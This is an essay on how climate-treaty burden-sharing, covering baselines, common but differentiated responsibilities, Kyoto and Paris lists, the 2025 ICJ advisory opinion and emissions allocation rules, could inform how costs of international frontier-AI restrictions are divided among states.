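# Climate Development Rights as a Precedent for Sharing the Burdens of AI Restrictions

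## What a baseline decides

Climate development rights are claims that limits on greenhouse gas emissions must not block the economic and social development of poor people or poor states. Governments and philosophers have argued over these claims for more than thirty years, as part of a wider dispute about who should cut emissions and who should pay. A comparable dispute is starting over artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted international agreements to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Any such limit would involve burden-sharing, which means dividing the costs and restraints of a common goal among states. Very few states have a company that builds frontier AI. The others would be giving up something they have never had, and people who agree on nearly all the facts can still disagree about whether that counts as a sacrifice.

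### Better off than what?

Anyone who says that a rule leaves a country better off is implicitly comparing the rule's effects with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether someone gains or loses. A status quo baseline is how things stand when states adopt the rule. A projection baseline is what would probably happen without the rule. An entitlement baseline is what a party has a right to, whether or not the party has it now.

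Suppose a state has no frontier AI company and, as a simplification, its people's welfare can be measured by a single number, which is 100 today. If states make no rule, ordinary growth and imported AI services will raise it to 105. Under the rule it will reach 110, because the states that continue building frontier AI have promised to share some of the proceeds. The state's government claims that it has a right to 130.

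| Baseline | Comparison | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 110 against 100 | Gain of 10 |
| Projection | 110 against 105 | Gain of 5 |
| Entitlement | 110 against 130 | Shortfall of 20 |

Two ministers can accept the first three numbers and still hold opposite views of the rule. They disagree about the fourth number, or about whether it should count at all, and no forecast will settle that disagreement.

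The single number also hides a choice about whose welfare matters. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge points out that what makes a poor country richer per head all too often makes most of its people poorer, citing Nigeria's oil revenues. A government's claim on behalf of its state may therefore do little for its citizens.

The status quo baseline has the advantage of being observable. The philosopher Mathias Risse held that comparisons with imaginary histories were too speculative, and that of the benchmarks he considered, only the historical record, which shows enormous gains in human welfare, made sense. Pogge replied by imagining that in the United States in 1845, the share of slaves in the population had been falling, slaves ate better than before and their owners treated them less brutally. None of this would weaken a slave's claim to be free. The example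 works because everyone now accepts that claim. It shows that better conditions do not answer a claim to something people have a right to, but it leaves open whether any state has a right to build frontier AI.

Whether poverty appears to have fallen between 1987 and 2004 depends on whether one looks at the number of poor people or their share of the population. On the World Bank figures that Pogge cites, the number of people living on less than $2 a day barely changed, from 2,497 million to 2,505 million, while their share of humanity fell from 50% to 39%.

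Economists usually prefer a projection baseline because it excludes whatever would have happened anyway. But it requires someone to describe a world that does not exist. In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, the political theorist Alan Patten considers the charge that the World Trade Organization (WTO) causes poverty, and asks what one should imagine in its place. Whether the charge holds depends on whether the alternative is no trade at all, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, or something else.

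With AI, choosing a baseline includes guessing how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that unrestricted development would take the example state to 112 if it went well and to 0 if it ended in disaster, while the rule would take it to 110 for certain. If the chance of disaster is one in sixteen, the expected level without the rule is 105, so the rule is a gain of 5, as in the table. If there is no chance of disaster, the rule leaves the state 2 worse off. If the chance is one in five, the expected level without the rule is 89.6 and the rule is a gain of 20.4. A government without frontier AI developers of its own may be in the uncomfortable position of negotiating with an estimate supplied by the states that would keep the technology.

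An entitlement baseline needs a theory of what people or states have a right to. Pogge keeps his deliberately minimal. He says that rich countries harm the global poor in so far as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order, and his only test of justice is that institutions must fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. Patten thinks this conflates a procedural standard, based on what would happen under fair rules, with a substantive one, based on whether everyone reaches some minimum, whatever the rules. He illustrates the procedural standard with invented figures. If 18 million people a year die of poverty under the existing order and 2 million would die under a fair one, the existing order causes 16 million deaths. He does not find the 16 million credible, because fair trade rules would not make governments adopt good policies at home.

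Patten's distinction matters for the 130 in the example. If by 130 the government means the position it would reach under fair rules, with the same access to chips and markets as everyone else, it might well try to build frontier AI, fail, and end at 108. The rule would then leave it at 110, which is above its entitlement, and it would be 20 short only if it had a right to the outcome of 130 itself.

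### Legitimacy and comparative benefit

Whether a rule is fair to a state is a separate question from whether the state ought to accept the authority of the institution that made it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) gives an influential answer to the second question for bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the climate regime built around the Kyoto Protocol. The paper defines a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule. This means that its agents may justifiably make rules and try to secure compliance, and that those subject to the rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they approve of each rule.

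They deliberately set the standard below full justice, because states disagree too much about justice for it to serve as a common test. They also argue that refusing to support any institution that falls short would defeat justice, since progress towards it needs working institutions. They instead require the ongoing consent of democratic states, enough openness for outsiders to challenge the institution's goals, and three substantive conditions: minimal moral acceptability, institutional integrity and comparative benefit. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. Institutional integrity means that it does not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

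Comparative benefit involves two comparisons. The first uses a projection baseline, since the institution has to provide benefits that states and people could not otherwise obtain. In the second, the institution's legitimacy comes into question if an alternative would provide significantly greater benefits and is feasible, morally acceptable and not too difficult to reach. If we treat the state's welfare for the moment as the benefit, the rule in the example passes the first comparison, 110 against 105. Its legitimacy is in question under the second if negotiators could with modest effort have produced a rule worth 118 to the same state. Neither comparison uses today's 100 or, directly, the 130, although the requirement of minimal moral acceptability acts as a low entitlement baseline. A restriction that left people without subsistence would fail that requirement, but one that only left their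 country without a frontier AI company almost certainly would not.

A restricted state can get only so much out of this, because the benefits in question are those of the institution as a whole. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution can have the right to rule without serving the self-interest of everyone under it. A state that ends at 103 when it would have had 105 has a grievance, but it has not shown that the regime is illegitimate. They also allow that an institution may fail one or two of the substantive conditions and still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough, no better arrangement is within reach, and it has the means and the will to correct the failing. Someone who expects disaster without a regime can excuse a good deal on those terms, so the choice of baseline again makes legitimacy depend on the probability of catastrophe.

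Comparative benefit also does not address an unequal division of the gains. If the example state rises from 105 to 110 while a leading state rises from 300 to 400, both are better off than without the rule. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the familiar complaint that rich members take unjustifiably more even when everyone benefits, but they do not try to resolve it. They propose that institutions provide the information and openness that let people keep debating it.

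### Exclusive regimes and latecomer states

The problem is sharpest in an exclusive AI regime, which lets some states develop frontier AI and restrains the rest. A ban that applied to everyone would be different. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, is a draft treaty under which every party, including the states leading in AI, would give up building such AI.

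Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes an exclusive regime in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A single multinational project would hold a legal or de facto monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They could invite others to join, and members would ban all frontier training outside the project. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which presents the same plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass any simple-majority decision alone. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

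The plan calls for countries outside the project to "actively benefit" from it, but whether they do depends on the baseline. If an outsider's welfare is 100 today and would later be 104 with the project or 105 without it, the project leaves the outsider better off than today but worse off than if nobody had founded it. Forethought gives two reasons for wanting outsiders to benefit, and they point to different baselines. One is to discourage theft of models, espionage and racing, which requires outsiders to do better than they could by stealing or racing. The other is fairness, and that baseline is a poor guide to it because a weak state that could never race would be owed nothing.

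Including the loss of trade in the baseline can also make a state that is worse off appear to gain. Suppose the example state had 100 before the project existed, exclusion from AI-related trade would push it down to 90, and the project offers it 95 for staying in good standing. Measured from exclusion, the offer is a gain of 5, but it leaves the state 5 below where it started. A projection baseline shows this loss only if it projects a world without the regime, rather than one in which the regime exists and the state stays outside. Buchanan and Keohane see the same difficulty in the WTO, where they doubt that a weak state's membership is voluntary when it would lose so much by staying out.

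The choice of baseline already shapes arguments about AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. He concedes that critics may call this an unfair divide, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could chafe at it. To the objection that it would antagonise China, he replies that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, whereas the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. Compared with the status quo in September 2024, when he wrote, that is a gain for China. A Chinese official who thought the controls wrongful would instead compare the agreement with a world without them, and would see it as a loss, though a smaller one than the controls impose.

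A latecomer state is one with no frontier AI developer when states adopt restrictions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places frontier development in two jurisdictions, the United States and China. If only the very most capable models count as frontier, the United States might be the only one, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On the usual count of two, every other state is a latecomer, including Germany and Japan as well as Nigeria and Bangladesh.

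So some latecomers are not poor, and some would be insiders. Eight of the nine founders in the Forethought plan are latecomers, while China, which is not a latecomer, is not among the founders. Most latecomers have played little part in making rules so far. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that about a hundred states had joined none.

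### The climate treaties

States built the climate regime through three main agreements.

- **1992:** the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate.
- **1997:** the Kyoto Protocol, to put binding emission targets on industrialised states.
- **2015:** the Paris Agreement, to hold warming well below 2°C, and if possible to 1.5°C, through plans that each state sets for itself.

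People who design institutions for AI more often look to models other than the climate treaties. Chesterman lists the International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as popular models, but the climate panel assesses science and leaves the division of burdens to governments. The case for the climate treaties is narrower and concerns the economic benefits that states forgo when they accept a limit. Finke, who surveys the Paris Agreement alongside arms-control and ozone agreements, compares the danger of extinction from AI with nuclear and biological weapons, but turns to environmental regulation for these forgone benefits. States have argued longer and more explicitly under the climate treaties than under any other body of treaties about how to divide that kind of cost between states that developed early and states that did not.

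The climate precedent fits AI imperfectly because the baselines differ. Every state already emitted greenhouse gases in 1992, so even the poorest had a status quo to defend, whereas a latecomer produces no frontier AI. Chesterman also calls climate a "stark warning", because action has been difficult even though the crisis moves slowly and scientists broadly agree about it, and neither is true of AI. States did agree, in all three treaties, on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), the principle that all states must protect the climate but their duties differ.

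## Deciding why states' duties may differ

When states accepted common but differentiated responsibilities, they agreed that their climate duties would be unequal, but not on the reason or on which states would get the lighter duties. A government that complains that a climate rule is too demanding is comparing the rule with the share of the burden it thinks it should carry, which is an entitlement baseline. To work out that share, it needs both a reason for treating states differently and a way of sorting them.

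### Contribution, capability and vulnerability

Governments have mostly based their arguments on contribution, capability and vulnerability. They have argued that the states that did most to cause the harm should do most about it, that states with more money, technology and administrative capacity should do more, and that the states most threatened by climate change should have lighter duties or more help. Galvao Ferreira observes in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* that no climate treaty lists the criteria for deciding how states' duties should differ. In negotiations, states have appealed to past emissions, current emissions, emissions per person, wealth, technology, institutions and stage of development.

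Contribution and capability often pick out the same countries, because many states that industrialised first also became rich first. The two criteria give different results when a country gets rich late. Suppose three states must share a cost of 100. An old industrial state produced 70% of their combined past emissions and earns 50% of their combined income. A newly rich state produced 25% of the emissions and earns 45% of the income. A poor, low-lying state accounts for 5% of each.

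| Rule for sharing the cost | Old industrial state | Newly rich state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| By past emissions | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| By income | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| By income, with the poor state exempt | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0 |

Exempting the poor state because of its vulnerability adds 5 to the combined burden of the other two. Basing duties on income instead of past emissions shifts 20 from the old industrial state to the newly rich one. Similarly, some of the hardest arguments in the climate negotiations over how duties should differ have been between developed countries and large emerging economies.

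In climate policy, all three grounds have served mainly as reasons to ask less of states that developed late. An exclusive AI regime would instead ask more of latecomers. Its defenders would have to justify unequal duties on a ground that CBDR does not provide, such as the danger of adding more developers.

### The wording of 1992 and 2015

In 1992, states wrote the principle into two texts that they negotiated in parallel, and they revised it in 2015. Rajamani (2026) compares the three versions in *Untangling the Gordian knot*. She is an international lawyer at Oxford who advised Vanuatu in the court case discussed below.

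| Text | Grounds for unequal duties | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 7 (1992) | Contributions to environmental degradation; technology and money | Developed countries "acknowledge the responsibility that they bear" |
| Framework Convention, Article 3 (1992) | Equity; respective capabilities | Developed countries "should take the lead" |
| Paris Agreement, Article 2.2 (2015) | Equity; respective capabilities; "different national circumstances" | Nobody, in this article |

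Principle 7 is the only one of the three that ties unequal duties to unequal contributions. It does not mention vulnerability. Although the declaration is not binding, the United States stated for the record that it accepted a leading role for developed countries because of their wealth, expertise and industrial experience, but rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied international obligations or liabilities. A state can accept a leading role because of its wealth without admitting wrongdoing, but if it accepts that role because of its emissions, other states may ask for compensation.

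Article 3 of the Convention leaves out states' contributions to climate change. Rajamani attributes this to negotiators being more cautious when drafting a binding treaty. They noted in the preamble that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, but deliberately did not connect this to any responsibility for those emissions. A separate paragraph of Article 3 addresses vulnerability, calling for full consideration of the special circumstances of developing countries, especially the most vulnerable.

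The United States also tried to limit the legal force of Article 3. Its amendments would have made the language discretionary, presented the principle as guidance, and confined it to the Convention so that it could not become customary international law. Customary law binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. Lawyers still disagree about whether CBDR is customary law, a general principle of law, or only "soft law", which influences states without binding them.

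The phrase "historical responsibility" appears only once in the decisions of the climate treaties' parties, in the preamble to the Cancún Agreements of 2010. After days of argument, the conference's Mexican presidency drafted the final text and presented it in the last hours for governments to accept or reject without negotiation. Governments, still shaken by the failure of the Copenhagen conference a year earlier, accepted it. Rajamani thinks the phrase would probably not have survived a negotiation.

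By then, developed countries wanted the principle to reflect how much the world economy had changed since 1992, and developing countries refused to reopen it. The mandate that states agreed in Durban in 2011 for what became the Paris Agreement therefore did not mention CBDR. Decisions in 2012 and 2013 referred only to the Convention's "principles". In late 2014, shortly after a joint statement by the United States and China, CBDR returned with the added words "in the light of different national circumstances", and the Paris Agreement kept this wording. Each government could present the addition at home as a success. China and India could argue that it changed nothing, since capabilities had always evolved, while the United States could argue that it allowed the categories of states to change.

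### Fixed lists and the Kyoto Protocol

In the 1990s, states sorted themselves into lists with different duties. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) sets out those duties. All parties to the Convention must compile inventories of their emissions, adopt programmes to address climate change and report on them. The parties in Annex I, which are the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe, must also adopt policies that limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to earlier levels. The parties in Annex II, a subset of Annex I that excludes the former communist states, must also give developing countries money and technology.

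The Kyoto Protocol expressed the division in numbers by setting binding targets for 37 states and the European Union. Together, they had to cut emissions by an average of 5% from their 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. China, India, South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia could all join without a target. The advantage of this method is that anyone can look up who is bound and check whether they complied. The Court noted that Kyoto's targets can still be used this way, even though the last commitment period ended in 2020.

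Rajamani points out that states put themselves on Annex I and that no criteria lay behind the list, although it roughly matched the membership at the time of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither moved to Annex I. Under the Convention, the parties can move a state between lists only if that state approves, so a state that prospers can stay where it is. Turkey, an OECD member, was on both Annex I and Annex II even though it considered itself a developing country. It joined the Convention only in 2004, after the other parties had agreed to take it off Annex II.

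The example of the three states shows how a list can become outdated. Suppose negotiators drew up the list when the newly rich state was still as poor as the low-lying one. They would have listed only the old industrial state, which would bear the whole cost of 100. The newly rich state now earns 45% of the combined income but would still owe nothing under that list. It would owe 25 if the states divided the cost by past emissions, and 45 if they divided it by income.

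In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement with new limits for developed countries unless the agreement also set new limits for developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy.

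China became the largest annual emitter in about 2006, before Kyoto's first commitment period had begun. Judged by contribution, a lighter duty for China than for the United States remained defensible for some time afterward, because China's emissions per person were still far lower and it had emitted much less in the past. But the list of states with binding targets gave no date or income level at which the lighter duty would end, so critics could describe a temporary allowance as a permanent exemption.

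States agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets, for 2013 to 2020, with fewer participants. Canada had left the protocol by 2013, and Japan and Russia took no new targets. The amendment that set the targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

A list of states with frontier AI would probably go out of date faster than a similar list in a climate agreement. Kyoto's first round of targets ended fifteen years after the conference that set them, whereas Finke puts China's lag in AI at about seven months.

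### Self-classification under the Paris Agreement

Developed countries would not accept lists again, and developing countries, especially the large emitters, did not want to give up the protection the lists had given them. Negotiators avoided the dispute by drafting a Paris Agreement that neither lists states nor refers to the older annexes. It still uses the terms "developed country Parties" and "developing country Parties" but defines neither, so each state decides which it is.

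States also choose their own targets, which every party must submit every five years in a plan called a nationally determined contribution. Developed countries "should" lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies, while the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. The final draft used "shall" for developed countries, but the American delegation insisted on "should" in the last hours of the conference. A binding target would probably have needed the consent of the US Senate, which had stopped the country from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol.

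Badanova (2025) notes in *Dynamic Differentiation and Common but Differentiated Responsibilities under the Paris Agreement* that the old division between developed and developing countries survives more clearly in finance. Developed countries "shall" provide finance to developing ones, so a state can avoid a duty to pay by calling itself developing. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, developed countries wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute to a new finance goal. The parties agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead" and developing countries free to contribute voluntarily.

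Self-classification can also produce pledges that fall short of the total burden. If the old industrial state offers 45, the newly rich state 20 and the poor state 2, the pledges add up to 67, which leaves 33 uncovered. Each government can still defend its offer by choosing a ground that suits it. The old industrial state can point to its share of income, the newly rich state to its modest past emissions, and the poor state to its exposure to floods.

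The parties have no procedure for deciding who should close such a gap. Galvao Ferreira notes that no mechanism reviews whether an individual state's contribution is adequate or fair. Every five years the parties review their collective progress, which can show that the total is 67 but not which states fell short. Since 2018 the rules have required each state to explain why its plan is fair and ambitious, but Rajamani finds that governments pick indicators that largely serve their own interests.

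The looser wording did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement either. The country left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. China, India, Russia, Japan, Brazil and the European Union are parties to the agreement. Iran signed it in 2016 but has not ratified it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 Convention. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States is still a party in December 2026. It has never been a party to the Kyoto Protocol.

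### The Court's opinion of July 2025

In 2023 the UN General Assembly, at the urging of Vanuatu and other states, asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what duties international law places on states to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow from a breach. The court's advisory opinion does not bind states but carries great weight as a statement of the law.

The Court went further than the treaties in explaining why states' duties may differ. It held that CBDR reflects a need to distribute burdens equitably, taking into account states' "historical and current contributions" to cumulative emissions as well as their current capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani says this decisively resolved the dispute, and notes that the texts contain no compelling evidence that the parties had agreed to it. The list of factors is open-ended, so it could later include other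 grounds.

The Court placed states on a spectrum instead of dividing them into two groups. The most developed states, with large past emissions and the means to make deep cuts, are at one end, and the least developed are at the other. In between are states that have "progressed considerably" since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and can do much more about it. The Court read the extra words in the Paris Agreement to mean that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static", which is close to what the United States had argued. It also said that a state's duties increase as its economy and capacity grow. This gives each side part of what it wanted, since both the past emissions of the old industrial states and the growth of the new ones add to their duties.

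The Court was more cautious about what the principle can do, holding that CBDR "does not establish new obligations" but guides the interpretation of treaties and customary environmental law. A developing country therefore cannot bring a claim on CBDR alone. It must base the claim on another duty, such as the duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and use CBDR to argue about how much that duty demands. The Court also declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle, which would make polluters bear the cost of their pollution, because it appears in none of the climate treaties and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them.

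The Court described CBDR as a manifestation of equity, and equity as a general principle that applies directly as law, but it left open whether CBDR has the same force. It held that a state's historical contributions partly determine how strict a standard applies to its Paris plan. For the customary duty to prevent harm, however, it called capability a "key factor" and did not explain how contributions would count. Rajamani sees why the Court might have hesitated. If past contributions raise the standard of care for the climate, it is unclear whether they also raise it for a river shared by two neighbouring states or for other kinds of pollution, and on what principle a court would draw the line.

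Customary law matters most for a state outside the treaties. According to the Court, such a state may meet its customary duties if its cooperation is equivalent to a party's. Otherwise, it must show that its policies comply with those duties. This would apply to the United States, at least for the Paris Agreement. But as long as the Court measures diligence mainly by capability, the American share of past emissions adds little definite support to the case against the United States.

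Vulnerability received the least attention. The General Assembly had asked about small island states and others that climate change affects most. The Court acknowledged that these states face greater harm but held that the same rules on remedies apply to every state injured by a breach of the law. As Papadaki (2026) explains, it treated any special position of vulnerable states as a matter for the rules that set duties, not for the rules on remedies.

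### Disagreement among the judges

Several judges attached their own views on CBDR to the Court's opinion. Xue Hanqin of China considered CBDR a general principle that applies directly as law and has content of its own, and said the Court's treatment left it with only "nominal effect". Vice-President Julia Sebutinde of Uganda argued that the principle should have produced "additional obligations" for developed countries. Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia accused the Court of drawing a "formalistic veil" over unequal contributions. In his view, CBDR is meant to distinguish the states that caused significant harm from those that suffer it, and it covers present and future inequities as well as past ones.

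Rajamani sympathizes with their disappointment but notes that none of the three gives a robust analysis of the principle's legal nature. Xue does not explain why she calls it directly applicable law, and the other two do not say precisely what kind of law it is.

By contrast, the joint declaration of Dalveer Bhandari of India and Sarah Cleveland of the United States gives more weight to capabilities and national circumstances than to past emissions, although the passage of the opinion that they cite also includes past emissions. They also warn that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card", since a state with limited means still has to use the means it has.

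Xue objects most sharply to the spectrum. Using criteria from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, she counts 40 developed states, 44 least developed states and 110 in between, or 57% of the total. She argues that without specific criteria, this middle group has no legal basis in the treaties and could shift burdens onto developing countries. Lovleen Bhullar, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Climate Protection and the “Global North-South Divide”* (2025), adds that the Court mentions the small past emissions of the least developed states but not those of the states in the middle.

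Rajamani replies that Xue is right about the missing criteria, but that the older categories never had any either. This answers the charge that the Court abandoned a principled system, but it does not help a government in the middle group work out what it owes. Such a government at least knew under the old lists that it had no target, whereas on the spectrum it knows only that its duties fall somewhere between those at the two ends and increase as the country grows.

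### From the wording to its application

Governments have already begun to emphasise the parts of the opinion that suit them. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the opinion in May 2026, the United Kingdom voted in favour. In *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution*, British diplomats welcomed the Court's recognition that development status is dynamic, and noted that neither advisory opinions nor General Assembly resolutions are legally binding.

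The Court said that states must cooperate to achieve either concrete emission targets or a method for working out each state's contribution. Rajamani calls this surprisingly prescriptive and, within the climate treaties, unachievable. States tried targets under Kyoto and moved away from them. Three decades of discussion about methods have produced little agreement.

She expects the opinion to have more effect outside the negotiations. Galvao Ferreira describes how national courts already use CBDR to decide whether a government is doing its fair share, and the 2025 opinion gives those courts a firmer basis for counting past emissions. Rajamani cites a 2026 Dutch case that used the opinion, brought by Greenpeace and eight citizens of the Caribbean island of Bonaire. But a national court can bind only its own government. Under the Paris Agreement, each state still decides for itself whether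 it belongs in the middle of the spectrum and what that requires of it, and no body has the power to place it there if it doesn't do so itself.

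## Choosing the starting point for shares

The climate treaties contain no formula for dividing emissions among states. Rajamani points out that even the words "distribute" and "burdens", which the Court used in 2025, do not appear in any of them. A government that wants to work out its fair share therefore has to choose its own rule, and every rule needs a starting number for each state, such as its past emissions, its population or its expected emissions.

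Suppose country A has 20 people and emits 80 units a year, while country B has 80 people and emits 20. They agree to cap their combined emissions at 60. Without the cap, A's emissions would have grown to 90 and B's to 60.

### Four ways to divide a cap

| Rule | Formula for each country | A | B | A per person | B per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Cap × its share of past emissions | 48 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
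| Equal shares per person | Cap × its share of the population | 12 | 48 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Contraction and convergence, at the halfway point | Cap × the average of those two shares | 30 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Equal percentage cuts from projections | Cap × its share of projected emissions | 36 | 24 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Grandfathering means giving out future shares in proportion to past use. If two countries each cut their emissions by 40%, a country that produced four-fifths of their combined emissions before the cut still produces four-fifths afterwards. *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg, 2019) gives the usual justification, which is that custom and long use create acquired rights. The rule is also easy to apply, since it needs only a record of emissions. But a state with no past use gets nothing, so a latecomer to AI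 would get no share if states divided up training compute (the number of calculations used to train AI models) in this way.

Regulators have often used grandfathering to hand out permits to companies. Governments had to give away at least 95% of permits in the first stage of the European Union's emissions trading system and at least 90% in the second, as Carl Knight notes in *What is grandfathering?* (2012). An alternative is benchmarking, where every steelmaker, for example, gets the same allowance per tonne of steel. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes tradable allowances for AI companies, cites evidence that grandfathering encourages less investment in efficient technology than benchmarking does.

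Equal shares per person rest on the idea that the atmosphere belongs equally to everyone. Under this rule, A would have to cut its emissions by 85%, while B could more than double its own. If the two could trade, A might buy some of B's allowance instead of cutting so far, and the rule would then partly serve to transfer money from A to B.

Contraction and convergence, a proposal from the Global Commons Institute, moves gradually from grandfathering to equal shares per person. The cap contracts over time, and the countries' shares converge by an agreed date. The choice of date can greatly affect how much a country receives. Suppose the cap falls steadily from 100 to zero over 40 years, for a total of 2,000 units, and the populations do not change. If the shares converge in a straight line over the first 20 years, A receives 900 units, or 45% of the total, with 20% of the people. If they converge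 over the full 40 years, it receives 1,200. Equal shares from the start would give it 400. A receives so much because most of the emissions happen in the early years, when the shares are still close to the old ones.

Equal percentage cuts from projections allow for growth that has not happened yet. Both countries emit 60% less than projected, which leaves B slightly above its present level. Economists call this a claims problem and compare it to dividing a bankrupt company's assets among its creditors. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) treats the world's remaining carbon budget as the assets and countries' projected emissions as the creditors' claims. Dividing the budget in proportion to claims gives the 36 and 24 in the table. Another standard rule, constrained equal awards, gives every claimant the same amount unless a claimant asked for less, which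 here means 30 each. This treats the two countries equally, but gives each person in A four times the allowance of each person in B.

Governments often supply their own projections, which is a problem when a higher projection brings a larger share. If B raised its forecast from 60 to 90 and nothing else changed, its share would rise from 24 to 30 and A's would shrink. Indonesia and Mexico have expressed pledges under the Paris Agreement as cuts from their own projected emissions, and a high projection makes such a pledge easier to keep.

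B's government could truthfully describe its 24 units as 4 more than it emits now, 36 less than it expected to emit, or half of the 48 it would get under equal shares. The first description uses a status quo baseline, the second a projection baseline and the third an entitlement baseline. Negotiators of actual treaties have tended to mix these baselines.

### Kyoto's base year

The Kyoto Protocol gave each state with a target an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012. The allowance was the state's emissions in its base year, normally 1990, multiplied by its target percentage and by five, for the five years. The percentage was 92% for most of these states but, as Knight points out, 108% for Australia and 110% for Iceland. So the allowances followed past emissions only loosely.

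A single base year favours states whose emissions happened to be high that year. Russia and Ukraine accepted targets of 100% of their 1990 levels, but their industries had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, and by 1997 both were emitting far less than in 1990. Suppose a state with such a target emitted 100 units in 1990 and 65 a year during the five-year target period. It would have 35 units to spare each year, or 175 in total, which it could sell to states that would otherwise miss their targets. Critics called these surpluses "hot air" because they let buyers emit more even though the sellers had made no effort to cut emissions.

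The surplus may still have helped persuade Russia to ratify the protocol in 2004. Russia had a large surplus to sell, and the protocol could not come into force without Russia after the United States rejected it.

Other states also benefited from the 1990 starting point. Britain was already switching from coal to gas for its own reasons, and Germany's 1990 total included emissions from East German factories that soon closed. Australia won a clause that let it count emissions from clearing land in its 1990 total. It had since cleared much less land, so the higher starting point made its target easier to meet. Former communist states could choose an earlier starting point. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987.

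When the parties set a second round of targets in 2012, they agreed to cancel any part of a state's new allowance that exceeded its average emissions from 2008 to 2010. For the states with the largest surpluses, this in effect replaced the 1990 baseline with a recent one. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected. They had treated the old baseline as an entitlement, while the other parties had come to see it as an accident of timing.

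### Kigali's later reference years

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Companies had adopted them to replace older coolants that the treaty was phasing out, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). By 2016 rich countries were well into this switch, but most developing countries were not. A baseline of recent HFC use would have recorded developing countries' use just before it rose sharply.

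Negotiators gave different groups of states different formulas. *Annex F*, a schedule from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), lists these formulas. The treaty text published by the UK government (2024) gives the same limits for developed countries as percentages of the baseline.

| Group | Baseline | Freeze | Cuts from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | Average HFC use in 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
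| Developing countries, Group 1 | Average HFC use in 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| Developing countries, Group 2 | Average HFC use in 2024–2026, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

The treaty applies these limits to production and consumption and counts the gases by their warming effect. Most developing countries, including China, are in Group 1. UNEP lists ten states in Group 2: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies. According to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* (2016), Russia and four other former Soviet states have a variant of the developed countries' formula. They add 25% of their HCFC baseline instead of 15%, and their first two cuts are 5% in 2020 and 35% in 2025.

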